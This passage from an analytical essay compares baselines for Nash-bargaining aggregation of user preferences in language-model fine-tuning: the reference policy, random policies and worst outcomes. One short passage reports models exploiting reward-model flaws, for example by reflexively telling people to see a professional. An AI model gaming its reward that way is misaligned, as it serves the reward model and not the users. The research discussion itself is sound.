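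Suppose 60 users prefer formal answers, 40 prefer casual ones, and nobody wants an evasive reply. Each user scores their favorite at 1 and everything else at 0. The reference policy gives formal answers 45% of the time, casual answers 45% and evasive replies 10%. Averaged over users, formal answers score 0.6, casual answers 0.4 and evasive replies 0.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes average reward minus the penalty. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/γ), then rescales the results to sum to one. The table uses γ = 1 for this policy and includes two other policies for comparison.

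| Policy | Formal | Casual | Evasive | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Average reward with KL penalty | 51.5% | 42.2% | 6.3% | 0.013 |
| A smaller change that helps everyone | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.010 |
| Nash rule, measured from the reference | 51% | 49% | 0% | 0.106 |

With the penalty, the model drifts only slightly, but the 40 users get fewer casual answers than before. This loss is avoidable, since the policy in the third row drifts less and makes all 100 users better off. Raising γ strengthens the penalty, which shrinks the loss but never removes it, because the formula always lowers the probability of a response that scores below the reference policy's average. Here that average is 0.45, and casual answers score 0.4.

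*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes the penalized objective as combining two preferences, one from the rewards and one from the reference policy, through a weighted geometric average. This helps explain the result, because the penalty favors what the reference policy tends to produce, regardless of how much each user liked it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that even a large majority can lose, using a case with three responses, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone likes Z best, X slightly and Y not at all, while a tiny minority likes only Y. The reference policy splits almost evenly between X and Y and hardly ever gives Z, but annotators mostly compare X or Y against Z. Because the minority strongly prefers Y, Y wins slightly more of those comparisons than X does, so a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices ranks Y above X.

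Fine-tuning may then move up to a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. That is too little to make Z common but enough to shift nearly all the probability from X to Y. The majority used to get a response they slightly liked half the time and now almost never do. Much of the blame belongs to the pooled reward model, which a developer with per-user reward models would avoid. Still, the penalty did nothing to catch the error. (Gölz and colleagues use a hard limit on KL divergence in this case, and prove that a limit and a penalty are equivalent.)

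### Wang and colleagues' reference rewards

In 2024, researchers tried building a reference into the reward itself. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if a rater would prefer it to some reference response. They train on the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of that and, when there are several objectives k, add the logarithms up:

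u(x, y) = sum over k of log sigmoid(r_k(x, y) − r_k,ref(x))

If the judgments on different objectives are independent for a given response, this sum is the log probability that the response is good on all of them. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two objectives, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same total, but their probabilities of being good on both objectives are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward is higher for the first, more balanced response.

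Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they drew 64 responses per prompt from the SFT model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the responses' rewards as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". When they trained for both objectives together, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. When they instead picked the best of several samples, they used the SFT model's median for both objectives.

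The transformed rewards beat raw rewards on each objective alone at every level of drift from the SFT model, according to two separate evaluator models. The combined test counted a response as a win only if it beat the SFT median on both objectives, and there the transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. The gap was largest at high drift, where models trained on raw rewards had learned to exploit flaws in the reward models. For instance, those trained for helpfulness tended to answer in lists, and those trained for harmlessness often told people to see a professional.

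Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately, on helpfulness only. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from theory, because it shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid alone, which is equivalent to using an arbitrary reference of zero for every prompt, did worse than using raw rewards.

Like the Nash rule, the transformed sum adds logarithms and gives less weight to objectives that are already doing well, but the weights differ. If g is the reward minus the reference, an extra point of reward has a weight of 1/g under the Nash rule and sigmoid(−g) under the transformed sum. At g = 2, these weights are 0.5 and 0.12. As g falls toward zero, the Nash weight grows without limit, while the transformed sum's weight rises only to 0.5. The transformed sum's weight never exceeds 1, however far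 the reward falls below the reference.

The method therefore doesn't guarantee that every objective stays at or above its reference. A response that scores one point below the reference on one objective and three above on the other has a 25.6% chance of being good on both. A response that exactly matches the reference on both has a 25% chance, so the method ranks the first response higher. The Nash rule, measured from the same references, would never choose a policy whose average falls below one of them. The transformed sum also isn't scale-invariant, and it applies to individual responses, whereas the Nash rule here applies to each user's average.

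Wang and colleagues also differ in treating the reference as a setting to tune. Lowering it for one objective makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. This is reasonable for helpfulness and harmlessness, which are properties a developer wants in a response. But users have a complaint if the developer moves their reference, so their baseline needs a better justification than good test results.

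### Reference-based gains in recent methods

Researchers have since used most parts of a reference-policy bargain, though usually in different combinations. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) mention in one sentence that the reward under a reference policy could replace each party's worst outcome as the zero point. Their paper, *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, is the first version of the pluralistic alignment paper discussed earlier.

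Some methods use the current model as the fallback, so the fallback changes during training. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes an approach that Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for training on several tasks. Each training step is a small Nash bargain among the tasks, and disagreement means not updating the model. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to language models with several reward objectives and keeps the usual KL penalty. Solving each bargain exactly would improve every objective if the step were small enough. But estimates are noisy and steps have a finite size, so an objective can get worse, and the next bargain then starts from that lower level.

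In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) maximize one objective while requiring a minimum level, or floor, on each of the others, in addition to a KL penalty. Since they don't know suitable floors in advance, they periodically reset each one to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved, and they make that version the new reference policy. They report that updating the reference makes training more stable. However, floors that are reset this way would be a weak promise to users. If the fraction were 0.9 and the model sat at the floor each time, ten resets would lower the floor to 35% of its original level. A developer who wants to promise no loss from fine-tuning has to save the original model and keep measuring from it.

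Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to set fixed floors on individual people's expected rewards. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, which makes each floor a linear constraint. The best policy under these constraints still maximizes a weighted sum of people's rewards, but it adds to the original weight of each person whose floor would otherwise be broken. One floor they suggest is the reward a person would expect from random choices, and a floor at the reference policy's reward would have the same form.

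They tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 annotators of language model responses. Without floors, both maximizing total reward and standard training on pooled feedback left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Floors prevented this, but stricter floors lowered the average reward, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. For a model with millions of users, a strict guarantee that no one loses could therefore let a few unusual users block changes that nearly everyone wants. The paper's framework also allows floors for groups, or a small tolerated loss for each person, which would be easier to satisfy but guarantee less.

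Other work on diverse users includes a reference policy but doesn't measure users' gains from it. *Projection Optimization* (2025) sets targets for different groups in raw expected reward and uses the reference policy only in the KL penalty. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) examines a popular training method that scores each response against others to the same prompt, and finds that this normalization can favor majority preferences. Relative scoring therefore doesn't protect minorities by itself. None of these methods trains a single language model to maximize the product of users' gains over a fixed reference policy.

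### Does the starting model give anyone a claim?

Measuring from the reference policy treats each user as entitled to the reward they would get under it. This entitlement needs a different defense from a negotiator's fallback, which the negotiator can get by refusing to agree. Users who refused would go on using the deployed model, and the developer may never have released the reference policy.

The most plausible argument for measuring from the model before fine-tuning is that the developer is responsible for the decision to fine-tune, so a user who ends up worse off has a complaint against that decision. This is a decent argument for using the earlier model as a floor. It is a weaker argument for using it as the baseline, because the baseline also affects how the Nash rule divides the improvements that remain once everyone is above the floor.

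The main objection is that some users start ahead for reasons that have nothing to do with fairness. People who wrote much of the training text, or whose tastes resemble those of earlier annotators, get a reference policy that suits them better. In the example with 60 and 40 users, the Nash rule leaves each side's starting share in place and divides only the remainder, 60 to 40. If the reference policy gave formal answers 70% of the time, casual ones 20% and evasive ones 10%, the result would be 76% formal and 24% casual. The 40 users would do much worse than the 49% they got when the reference policy was even-handed, although nobody's preferences have changed.

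Some evidence suggests that models start closer to some groups than others, although it comes from models' ratings of text, not from users' rewards. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, finds that models' judgments are systematically far from those of one demographic group, even though that group was the largest in the annotator pool, with 169 people. Recruiting more annotators from a group evidently doesn't ensure that models will match its views.

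*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, and corrects for some groups having more annotators per item than others. With that correction, the gaps between groups shrank substantially in the base models, and a few reversed. In the instruction-tuned models, the gaps by race shrank but kept the same direction in every model. This suggests that earlier tuning, and not only pretraining, gives some groups an advantage. That can easily happen in a setup like Wang and colleagues', where the SFT model had already trained on the preferred answers from the helpfulness data, so one of the two objectives had a head start before they were combined.

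A different baseline would remove only part of this advantage, because the reference policy also limits what fine-tuning can achieve. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* follows standard practice and allows only responses that the reference policy could produce, and the KL penalty keeps the rare ones rare. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) gives an example with five possible responses in which the user's favorite is very unlikely under the base model. The user gets a utility of 1.06 when all the available reward goes to that favorite, and 1.39 when good responses that are already common are rewarded too. So a user with unusual tastes may have to settle for a second choice whichever baseline the developer picks.

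Such users may also have less accurate reward models. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that algorithms that predict individual annotators' responses do better on people who agree with others, and finds no significant benefit from more annotations per person. Checking whether anyone has become worse off would then be least reliable for the people most likely to have started behind.

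The standard reply is that any supposedly neutral starting point also needs justification. In this example, the seemingly fair 60–40 split comes from applying the Nash rule with a baseline of zero, which means measuring from a model that always gives the evasive reply. It isn't obvious why that model should have any special standing. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a related point about their own framework, which is that choosing its settings concentrates power in whoever chooses them, but standard training already makes such choices implicitly through who gets to label the data.

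The reply works against the claim that dropping the reference policy solves the problem, but it doesn't show that the reference policy is fair. Under any bargaining rule, the developer can't both correct the advantage that the reference policy gives some people and promise that nobody will end up worse off than before training. For example, if the reference policy gives formal answers 70% of the time, moving to 60% makes the 60 people who prefer formal answers worse off.

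How much this matters depends on how good the reference policy already is. Suppose the developer measures from a much earlier checkpoint that gives formal answers 7% of the time, casual ones 2% and useless ones 91%. The ratio of formal to casual answers is the same as before, but there is far more improvement to share. The Nash rule then gives 62% formal and 38% casual answers, close to the result of measuring from zero. Using an early checkpoint makes the objection much less serious, but it also makes the promise nearly worthless, since the 40 users could count on a casual answer only 2% of the time.

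## The case for measuring from a random policy

If the reference policy unfairly favors some users from the outset, the obvious alternative is to measure from a random policy. A random policy has no training text and no earlier annotators, so no group's tastes can have shaped it. The developer could always deploy it, as with the reference policy, and so can still guarantee that no user will end up below the baseline.

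But "random" can mean at least three things here:

- A coin flip: the model faces two given responses and picks each half the time.
- A uniform draw: the model picks from a list, and every response on it has the same probability. This is the uniform policy of the earlier sections.
- A random dictator: the developer picks a user at random, and the model gives the response that user likes best.

In the running example, user 1 scores responses A, B and C at 4, 0 and −2, and user 2 scores them at 0, 4 and −4. A uniform draw from the three responses gives user 1 an average of 0.67 points and user 2 an average of 0. A random dictator is equivalent here to a coin flip between A and B, and gives each user 2 points on average. A coin flip between A and C gives them averages of 1 and −2.

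### Halfway between best and worst

The coin flip has the best claim to favor nobody. Wojtowicz and colleagues build it into their definition of welfare. In their framework, a model chooses between two responses, y and y′, and picks y with probability p. User i's welfare is

average over pairs of (r_i(y) − r_i(y′)) × (p − 1/2)

The "minus 1/2" comes from subtracting the coin flip's expected reward. The model's expected reward on a pair is p × r_i(y) + (1 − p) × r_i(y′), the coin flip's is 1/2 × r_i(y) + 1/2 × r_i(y′), and the difference is the expression above. So their "welfare" is the gain V_i − d_i with the coin flip as the baseline. If a user likes y three points more than y′ and the model picks y 90% of the time, the user gains 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points.

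Suppose another policy reverses every choice, picking y with probability 1 − p. Each user's gain keeps its size but changes sign. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that the set of effects a model can achieve is symmetric about the coin flip. The coin flip therefore puts every user exactly halfway between their worst and best outcomes. This may be the strongest sense in which a baseline can be impartial without comparing one user's points with another's.

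Because of this symmetry, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the same policy whether the developer measures from the coin flip or from each user's worst outcome, provided a_i is the best user i could get from any policy. A user who is 40% of the way from the middle to the top is 70% of the way from the bottom to the top, and the same conversion applies to everyone. The Nash rule can still pick different policies from the two starting points.

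With three or more responses, a random choice no longer puts everyone halfway up their range. In the running example, the uniform draw leaves user 2 halfway between −4 and 4, but user 1 only 44% of the way from −2 to 4. Where a user starts depends on how many of the listed responses they like, from near the bottom of their range if they like only one to near the top if they like most.

Flipping a coin between two responses treats them impartially, but it doesn't correct for how the pair was produced. Suppose the developer draws both responses independently from the reference policy. Flipping a coin between them is then equivalent to drawing one response from that policy, so on average it gives each user exactly what the reference policy would. Each user is still halfway between the best and worst results that these pairs allow, but if the reference policy rarely writes the kind of answer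 a user wants, even that user's best result may be poor.

### Four floors

Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize a weighted sum of welfare subject to the floors described earlier, rather than bargaining from the coin flip. They suggest four levels for these floors. The earlier example of 60 users who prefer formal answers and 40 who prefer casual ones shows how the levels differ. The model can answer only in those two styles, each user scores their preferred style at 1 and the other at 0, and all users have equal weight. Each user can gain at most 0.5 over a coin flip.

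| Floor | What each user is guaranteed | Formal answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% |
| Random model | To be no worse off than under a coin flip | 50% |
| Random dictator | To be no worse off than if a randomly picked user decided | 60% |
| Tolerated loss | To lose at most a set fraction of their best possible gain (here 5%) | 52.5% |
| Max-min | The highest level that the developer can guarantee to everyone at once | 50% |

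Requiring that no user be worse off than under a random model forces the model to flip a coin here, and would do so even if only one of 100 users disagreed with the rest. This requirement is less restrictive when the model faces many prompts, because it applies to each user's average across prompts.

The units of a user's rewards don't affect which policies meet the first three floors in the table, because doubling a user's scores doubles both the user's welfare and the floor. Units do affect the max-min floor, which compares welfare levels between users, and the sum that the developer maximizes once everyone is above the floor. Using the coin flip as a floor therefore doesn't avoid the problem of incomparable units, but using it as the baseline for the Nash rule avoids it.

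An appendix to the paper describes a looser constraint called public spirit. It lets a user lose in proportion to what the population gains, measured from a reference such as the random model or the status quo. At the middle setting, a user may lose one point for each point that the average user gains. In the 60–40 example, a user who prefers casual answers loses five points for each point of average gain, so even this constraint requires a coin flip.

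### Tests on four sets of human choices

To see what these rules would do to real people, Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices between pairs of options from four areas:

- Kidney allocation: respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Five features described each patient, including years of waiting and life-years gained.
- Food distribution: people with a stake in 412 Food Rescue, a charitable program, chose between recipients described by seven features, such as poverty and distance.
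- Trolley problems: participants in the Moral Machine, an online experiment, chose between two groups made up of 20 types of character.
- Language model responses: the Community Alignment dataset holds over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in five countries. The researchers reduced each response to 15 interpretable features.

They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, then calculated how each rule would affect everyone if a model faced the same pairs. They didn't train a language model under each rule. The table's first three columns of figures come from a check of how well the estimated preferences predicted choices the researchers had held back. The last two come from the test of a random dictator who is equally likely to be any participant.

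| Dataset | People | Choices per person | Held-back choices predicted | Welfare lost under a random dictator | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 87.8% | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food distribution | 19 | 45 | 79.5% | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 200 | 69 | 60.1% | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is relative to the highest total welfare any policy could achieve. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people favoring each option. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they split evenly. The random dictator's loss is smaller when people agree more, because a randomly picked person then usually wants what most others want.

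Since this measure of welfare starts at the coin flip, a coin flip would lose 100%. The random dictator captures between 58% and 84% of everything there is to gain over it. The two baselines are both "random", but a developer who bargains from the random dictator has far less left to share out. (These totals add up different people's welfare, so they rely on the estimated units being comparable.)

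A random dictator doesn't protect everyone either, since some annotators in the Community Alignment data did worse under it than under a coin flip. Still, in all four datasets, welfare varied least from person to person under the random dictator, at least when the researchers assumed that people choose very consistently.

All of these guarantees concern estimated preferences, and for the trolley problems the estimates are poor. They predicted held-back choices correctly 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also badly overconfident, with a log loss (which penalizes confident mistakes) of 1.005, compared with 0.69 for treating every choice as 50–50. A floor that holds for these estimates may not hold for the actual participants. The kidney data support much firmer conclusions, partly because each person made hundreds of choices. Letting preferences depend on squared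 features improved both measures of fit only for the kidney data, and ignoring those features reduced total welfare there by just 1.1%.

### The random dictator as a fallback

Philosophers have considered the random dictator as a disagreement point in work on moral uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study a person who must act without knowing which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargainers and apply a version of the Nash rule that gives more weight to theories the person finds more credible. No real negotiation takes place, so someone has to choose the disagreement point, as in a developer's simulated bargain.

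One of their candidates is the random dictator point, where the person follows each theory's favorite option with a probability equal to their confidence in that theory. (They don't endorse bargaining itself. The 2019 draft tentatively prefers maximizing expected moral value, while the published article leaves the question open.)

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give a reason for this fallback. In one version of their theory, each moral theory holds a lottery ticket for the right to decide, and theories may agree in advance on what the winner will do. Applied to users, this means that everyone has an equal right to decide and gives it up only for something better. A random dictator therefore seems to offer a more relevant kind of equality than a uniform draw, which treats responses equally rather than people.

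In one of their examples, two equally credible theories score three options at (10, 10), (20, 5) and (16, 8). The second option scores highest under the first theory, and the first option scores highest under the second theory. A random dictator would therefore choose each of these two options half the time, for average scores of 15 and 7.5. The third option beats those averages under both theories, and the Nash rule picks it.

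In the running example, however, there is no such compromise. The random dictator picks A half the time and B half the time, which gives each user 2 points. Every efficient policy has a total of 4 points, so no policy can improve on this for both users, and they have nothing to bargain over. The same happens with the 60 and 40 users, where the random dictator gives formal answers 60% of the time and any change hurts one side.

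Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when there are only two options and two theories disagree about which is better, the Nash rule measured from each theory's worst outcome picks the random dictator point. In such a conflict, the random dictator point is better treated as the outcome of bargaining than as its starting point.

Bargaining from the random dictator's outcome becomes useful when a good compromise is nobody's favorite. In another of their examples, the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories. The random dictator never picks the middle option and gives each theory 0.5 on average, less than the 0.7 each would get from the compromise. Users can also gain from trading when they care about different prompts, as in the earlier two-prompt example, where a random dictator amounts to the uniform policy.

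How bad a random dictator can be depends on what we assume about preferences. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) measures each person's dissatisfaction with an outcome as its distance from that person's ideal. Under this measure, the expected total dissatisfaction from a random dictator is at most twice the minimum. Because dissatisfaction is a distance, two people with nearby ideals can't rate the same outcome very differently.

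Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictator can do arbitrarily badly when preferences can have any strength. Suppose one user prefers y by 200 points and 99 others prefer y′ by one point each. The total is higher with y, but the random dictator picks y only 1% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. This criticism assumes that points are comparable across users.

Users may get some of the random dictator's protection even if it isn't the baseline. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) notes that most bargaining rules satisfy midpoint domination, meaning each of n parties gets at least 1/n of their best outcome. This guarantee is substantial for two users, who each get at least half, but it is almost nothing for a million. With that many users, what each one gets from a random dictator depends mostly on how many others share their tastes.

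Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the random dictator's average effects, or come as close as the developer likes, so nobody has to draw lots at each prompt. They also show that standard training on pooled feedback approaches the same result if annotators always choose the response they prefer, each annotator supplies the same share of the labels on every pair, and the pairs in training match those the model will face.

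Some people will object to leaving a moral choice to chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a trolley case in which the decision-maker has 10% confidence in a theory that recommends pushing a man to his death to save two others. Under the lottery, the decision-maker would push him with 10% probability. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take the option the lottery would be most likely to select, but for the 60 and 40 users this amounts to majority rule, with formal answers every time.

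The objection seems weaker for a model that answers similar questions millions of times. Over many answers, the 40 users get the style they prefer 40% of the time, whereas the man on the bridge gets only one draw. The objection is still strong when a single answer matters a great deal.

### Copies on the list

The uniform draw usually leaves something to bargain over, because a list tends to include some bad responses. But the baseline depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose someone adds A′, which differs from A by one word and gets the same scores from both users. User 1's baseline rises from 0.67 to (4 + 4 + 0 − 2)/4 = 1.5, while user 2's stays at 0. The table gives the Nash result for this list and some others, counting copies of A together with A.

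| Responses on the list | Baselines of users 1 and 2 | Probability of A-type responses |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.67 and 0 | 0.583 |
| A, A′, B, C | 1.5 and 0 | 0.688 |
| A, B, B′, C | 0.5 and 1 | 0.438 |
| A, B, C, C′ | 0 and −1 | 0.625 |
| A, B | 2 and 2 | 0.500 |

Users' preferences and the rewards that efficient policies can deliver stay the same throughout this table. With ten copies of A on the list, the probability of A-type responses would reach 0.896. Anyone who can add entries to the list can therefore push the model toward a response by adding a few rewordings of it.

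Adding copies of C also matters, although both users like C least and no efficient policy uses it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that adding such options should make no difference. They imagine a grantmaker choosing among three reasonable applications when a fourth arrives, for a research project that is not a serious contender under either of two moral theories. Very plausibly, the grantmaker should choose among the first three as before. They count it against a disagreement point if adding a dominated option can shift it, and adding one can shift the uniform draw.

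Reward models have a similar weakness. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons isn't robust to near-duplicate responses. The fitted scores depend on each response's average win rate against the others in the dataset. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with another, its average is 40%. Adding a near-copy of the second rival lowers the average to 30%, even though nobody likes the response any less. In a case study with language models as annotators, adding near-copies of some answers to a single prompt changed the standard reward model significantly more than a version designed to resist them.

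The uniform baseline is also an average over a list, so it goes wrong in the same way, but better reward models won't fix it. In the table above, the copies change the result even though every score is exactly right.

### Which list?

Drawing uniformly from all possible strings of text would avoid the need to choose a list, but almost all of those strings are gibberish. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^286 strings of 200 characters. If 10^100 of those were sensible answers to the prompt, a random draw would produce one about once in 10^186 tries.

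If the disagreement point were a policy that outputs random text, each user's baseline would be the score their reward model gives to nonsense. People rarely compare strings of random letters, so the training data doesn't determine those scores, yet they would strongly affect the bargain. If user 1's reward model scored gibberish at −10 and user 2's scored it at −11, the Nash rule would choose A 62.5% of the time. If the scores were −10 and −14, it would always choose A.

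A more sensible random policy draws from a short list of reasonable responses. Theoretical work on alignment often assumes such a list. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume a fixed set of candidate responses and allow a uniform choice among them as the reference policy. One of their experiments uses people's ratings of four coffees, where the list is the coffees that were served. An open-ended prompt has no such list, so someone has to write one.

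If the developer fills the list by sampling from the reference policy, the baseline again depends on the model's history. In the running example, ten typical samples would contain one A, six Bs and three Cs, so a uniform draw from those ten reproduces the reference policy. The Nash rule then gives A with probability 0.325, as before. If the developer removes the duplicates first, the probability rises to 0.583. How thoroughly the developer removes duplicates can therefore determine which of the two baselines is used.

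Procaccia and colleagues offer a more systematic remedy for reward models, giving a response less weight the more it resembles others. The same idea works for the baseline. If A and A′ count for half a response each, user 1's baseline returns to 0.67 and the probability of A-type responses to 0.583. If the similarity measure gives them three-quarters each, the probability is 0.643. Because the result depends on the similarity measure, the developer also has to defend that measure.

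The guarantee assumes that each annotator gives similar scores to responses that are close together in feature space. That's reasonable when one adjective replaces another, but it can fail when two medical answers differ only by the word "not", because a crude similarity measure might rate them as nearly identical.

Weighting also doesn't help if the list contains five formal answers that really differ and only one casual answer. A curator could instead balance the list by people, with one entry per user for that user's favorite response, even if several users share the same favorite. A uniform draw from that list is exactly the random dictator. Adding reworded copies of A would no longer change anything. But in the running example the list would contain only A and B, and there would be nothing left to bargain over.

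## The case for measuring from each user's worst outcome

Adding reworded copies of a response to the list, such as ten near-copies of A, changes each user's average score under a uniform draw but not their lowest score. To use the lowest score as the baseline, the developer takes the lowest score that user i's reward model gives any response on each prompt and averages these scores over the prompts. In the running example, C is the worst response for both users, so the baselines are −2 and −4, and the Nash rule gives A 75% of the time.

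### A zero that comes from preferences alone

Once the developer has fixed the list of responses, this baseline depends only on what users want. In the running example, the reference policy leans toward B and the deployed model leans toward A, but reversing either lean would not change d_1 or d_2. No user gets a better baseline because they wrote much of the training text or because an earlier round of tuning suited them.

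*Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont, 2018) makes a similar argument in general terms. If a collective ranking may depend only on people's preferences over the relevant outcomes, and those outcomes have no further structure, then nothing outside them can serve as a natural reference point. A developer's position is slightly different because the reference policy and the deployed model both exist, but the argument still applies if the developer thinks those models shouldn't affect anyone's share.

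The worst-outcome baseline also keeps every gain at zero or above under any policy, so the product of gains always makes sense. If a developer starts training from the reference policy and also measures gains from it, every gain begins at zero, where the logarithm is undefined. The same starting model normally has positive gains when measured from the worst outcomes, so training can begin without a workaround.

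There is also always something to bargain over, because a random dictator would put everyone above their minimum, except users who are indifferent among all the responses. The midpoint guarantee mentioned earlier applies here as well, so with two users, each gets at least halfway from their minimum to the most they could get.

Measuring from each user's worst outcome gives up the guarantee that fine-tuning leaves nobody worse off. User 2 gets 1 point from this bargain, compared with 1.2 under the reference policy.

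### Common and personal minimums

The idea of multiplying gains over a very bad outcome goes back to Kaneko and Nakamura's *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They wanted to rank lotteries over social outcomes, not predict how negotiators behave. Their ranking multiplies people's utility gains over an outcome called the origin, which has to be among the worst for everyone.

In the example of 60 users who prefer formal answers and 40 who prefer casual ones, the evasive reply can serve as the origin because every user scores it at 0 and scores nothing lower. If the developer removes it from the list, no remaining reply can serve as the origin, because each side's worst outcome is the other's favorite.

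Personal minimums still work in that case. Sprumont (2017), in *Relative Nash welfarism*, sets each person's own worst outcome to zero and ranks lotteries by the product of the resulting utilities. Each side's minimum is still 0 after the evasive reply is removed, so the Nash rule still gives formal answers 60% of the time. But no model could put all 100 users at their minimums at once. Kaneko and Nakamura's origin could actually occur, and so could the breakdown of talks in Nash's theory. A list of personal minimums may not describe any possible outcome, and if it doesn't, it isn't really a disagreement point.

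Sprumont shows that only this ranking meets three conditions. It must place one lottery above another if everyone prefers it. It must not depend on who holds which preferences. It must also satisfy Independence of Harmless Expansions, which means that adding an outcome everyone finds at least as good as their previous worst outcome can't change how the existing lotteries compare. The 2018 article extends the approach to people who disagree about probabilities.

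To see what the third condition rules out, suppose someone adds a response E to the running example, which user 1 scores at 7 and user 2 at −4. Neither user's minimum changes, and the Nash rule still chooses A 75% of the time and B the rest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises the probability of A from 57% to 82%, because user 1's best possible score is now higher. The rescaled sum described earlier, which sets each user's worst score to 0 and best to 1, switches from always choosing A to always choosing B, because user 1's scores now span a wider range, so each of that user's points counts for less.

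Sprumont argues that insensitivity to the top of the range is useful because the best outcome is often hard to identify. One example concerns research on treatments for two diseases, with one patient suffering from each. If excellent treatments are possible for both diseases, the rescaled sum ranks a good treatment for the first alone equal to a good treatment for the second alone. If no excellent treatment could exist for the second disease, the rescaled sum favors treating the second. The comparison therefore depends on a medical possibility that nobody may be able to assess. The Nash product doesn't depend on that possibility, although in this example both products are zero anyway because each option leaves one patient with nothing.

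The worst outcome in that example is plainly no treatment. For a language model, the worst outcome seems harder to identify than the best. A developer can roughly estimate the best available answer by sampling many good ones, but there is hardly any limit to how insulting, misleading or dangerous an answer could be. Sprumont's ranking still requires the correct worst outcome for each person.

Measuring downward from each user's best outcome would avoid this requirement, but the corresponding rule minimizes the product of users' shortfalls, which is zero whenever one user gets everything they want. In the running example, the shortfalls are 4(1 − p) and 4p, where p is the probability of A. The rule would choose always A or always B, which it would rank equally.

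### The 2024 algorithm and the data it needs

Zhong, Deng and colleagues applied the worst-outcome baseline to human feedback in the March 2024 version of their paper. They pool comparisons from all the parties, each a person or group with its own preferences, to learn features that matter to everyone. They set the zero separately for each prompt. When the policy answers prompt x with response y, party i's gain is

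r_i(x, y) − (the lowest r_i(x, y′) among all responses y′)

To guard against estimation errors, the method judges each policy by the least favorable reward functions that are still plausible given the data.

The paper also bounds how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. With this baseline, the bound requires comparisons that cover each party's worst responses as well as the responses of the best policy. The reason is easiest to see if we write the reward as a weighted sum of features, as Zhong and colleagues do. Let φ(x, y) be the list of features of a response and w_i the list of party i's weights on them. The gain is then

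w_i · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y_worst)]

An error in a weight affects the gain whenever the chosen response and the worst response differ in that feature.

Suppose annotators see only polite answers, which vary in how detailed they are. Their choices show how much each party values detail but not how much it minds rudeness. A developer comparing two polite answers doesn't need to know the weight on rudeness, because it affects both equally. But if a party's worst response is a rude one, that party's gain under every polite policy depends on the unknown weight. More comparisons between polite answers won't help, since none of them varies rudeness.

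The 2026 revision, which uses a fixed constant, requires less data coverage because its bound only needs the data to cover the best policy's responses well.

Meeting the 2024 requirement would be awkward in practice. Feedback usually comes from comparing plausible answers, so a developer would have to write bad ones on purpose and ask people to judge them. Different parties have different worst responses, which multiplies the work. Reward models also tend to be least reliable on responses unlike those they were trained on.

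Cautious estimates don't necessarily protect the bargain from this gap. If the data leave a party's minimum uncertain, the least favorable estimate puts it close to the value of the chosen response, which makes the party's gain look small. Because the Nash rule gives more weight to small gains, poor data can give a party extra influence, just as a higher baseline would.

### When the minimum is far away

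Even with perfect estimates, a very low minimum changes how the Nash rule behaves. A very low baseline shared by everyone brings the rule close to a plain sum, as shown earlier, but personal minimums can lie at very different distances. Take some serious option as a starting point, and let L_i be its distance above user i's worst outcome. If another serious option changes user i's reward by t_i, the logarithm of the gain becomes

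log(L_i + t_i) = log(L_i) + t_i/L_i − t_i²/(2L_i²) + …

Suppose the serious options differ by 4 points for a user whose worst outcome is 100 points below them. The second term on the right is then 0.04 and the third is 0.0008. With numbers like these, the logarithm is nearly a straight line over the range that matters, and the Nash rule comes close to maximizing

V_1/L_1 + V_2/L_2 + … + V_n/L_n

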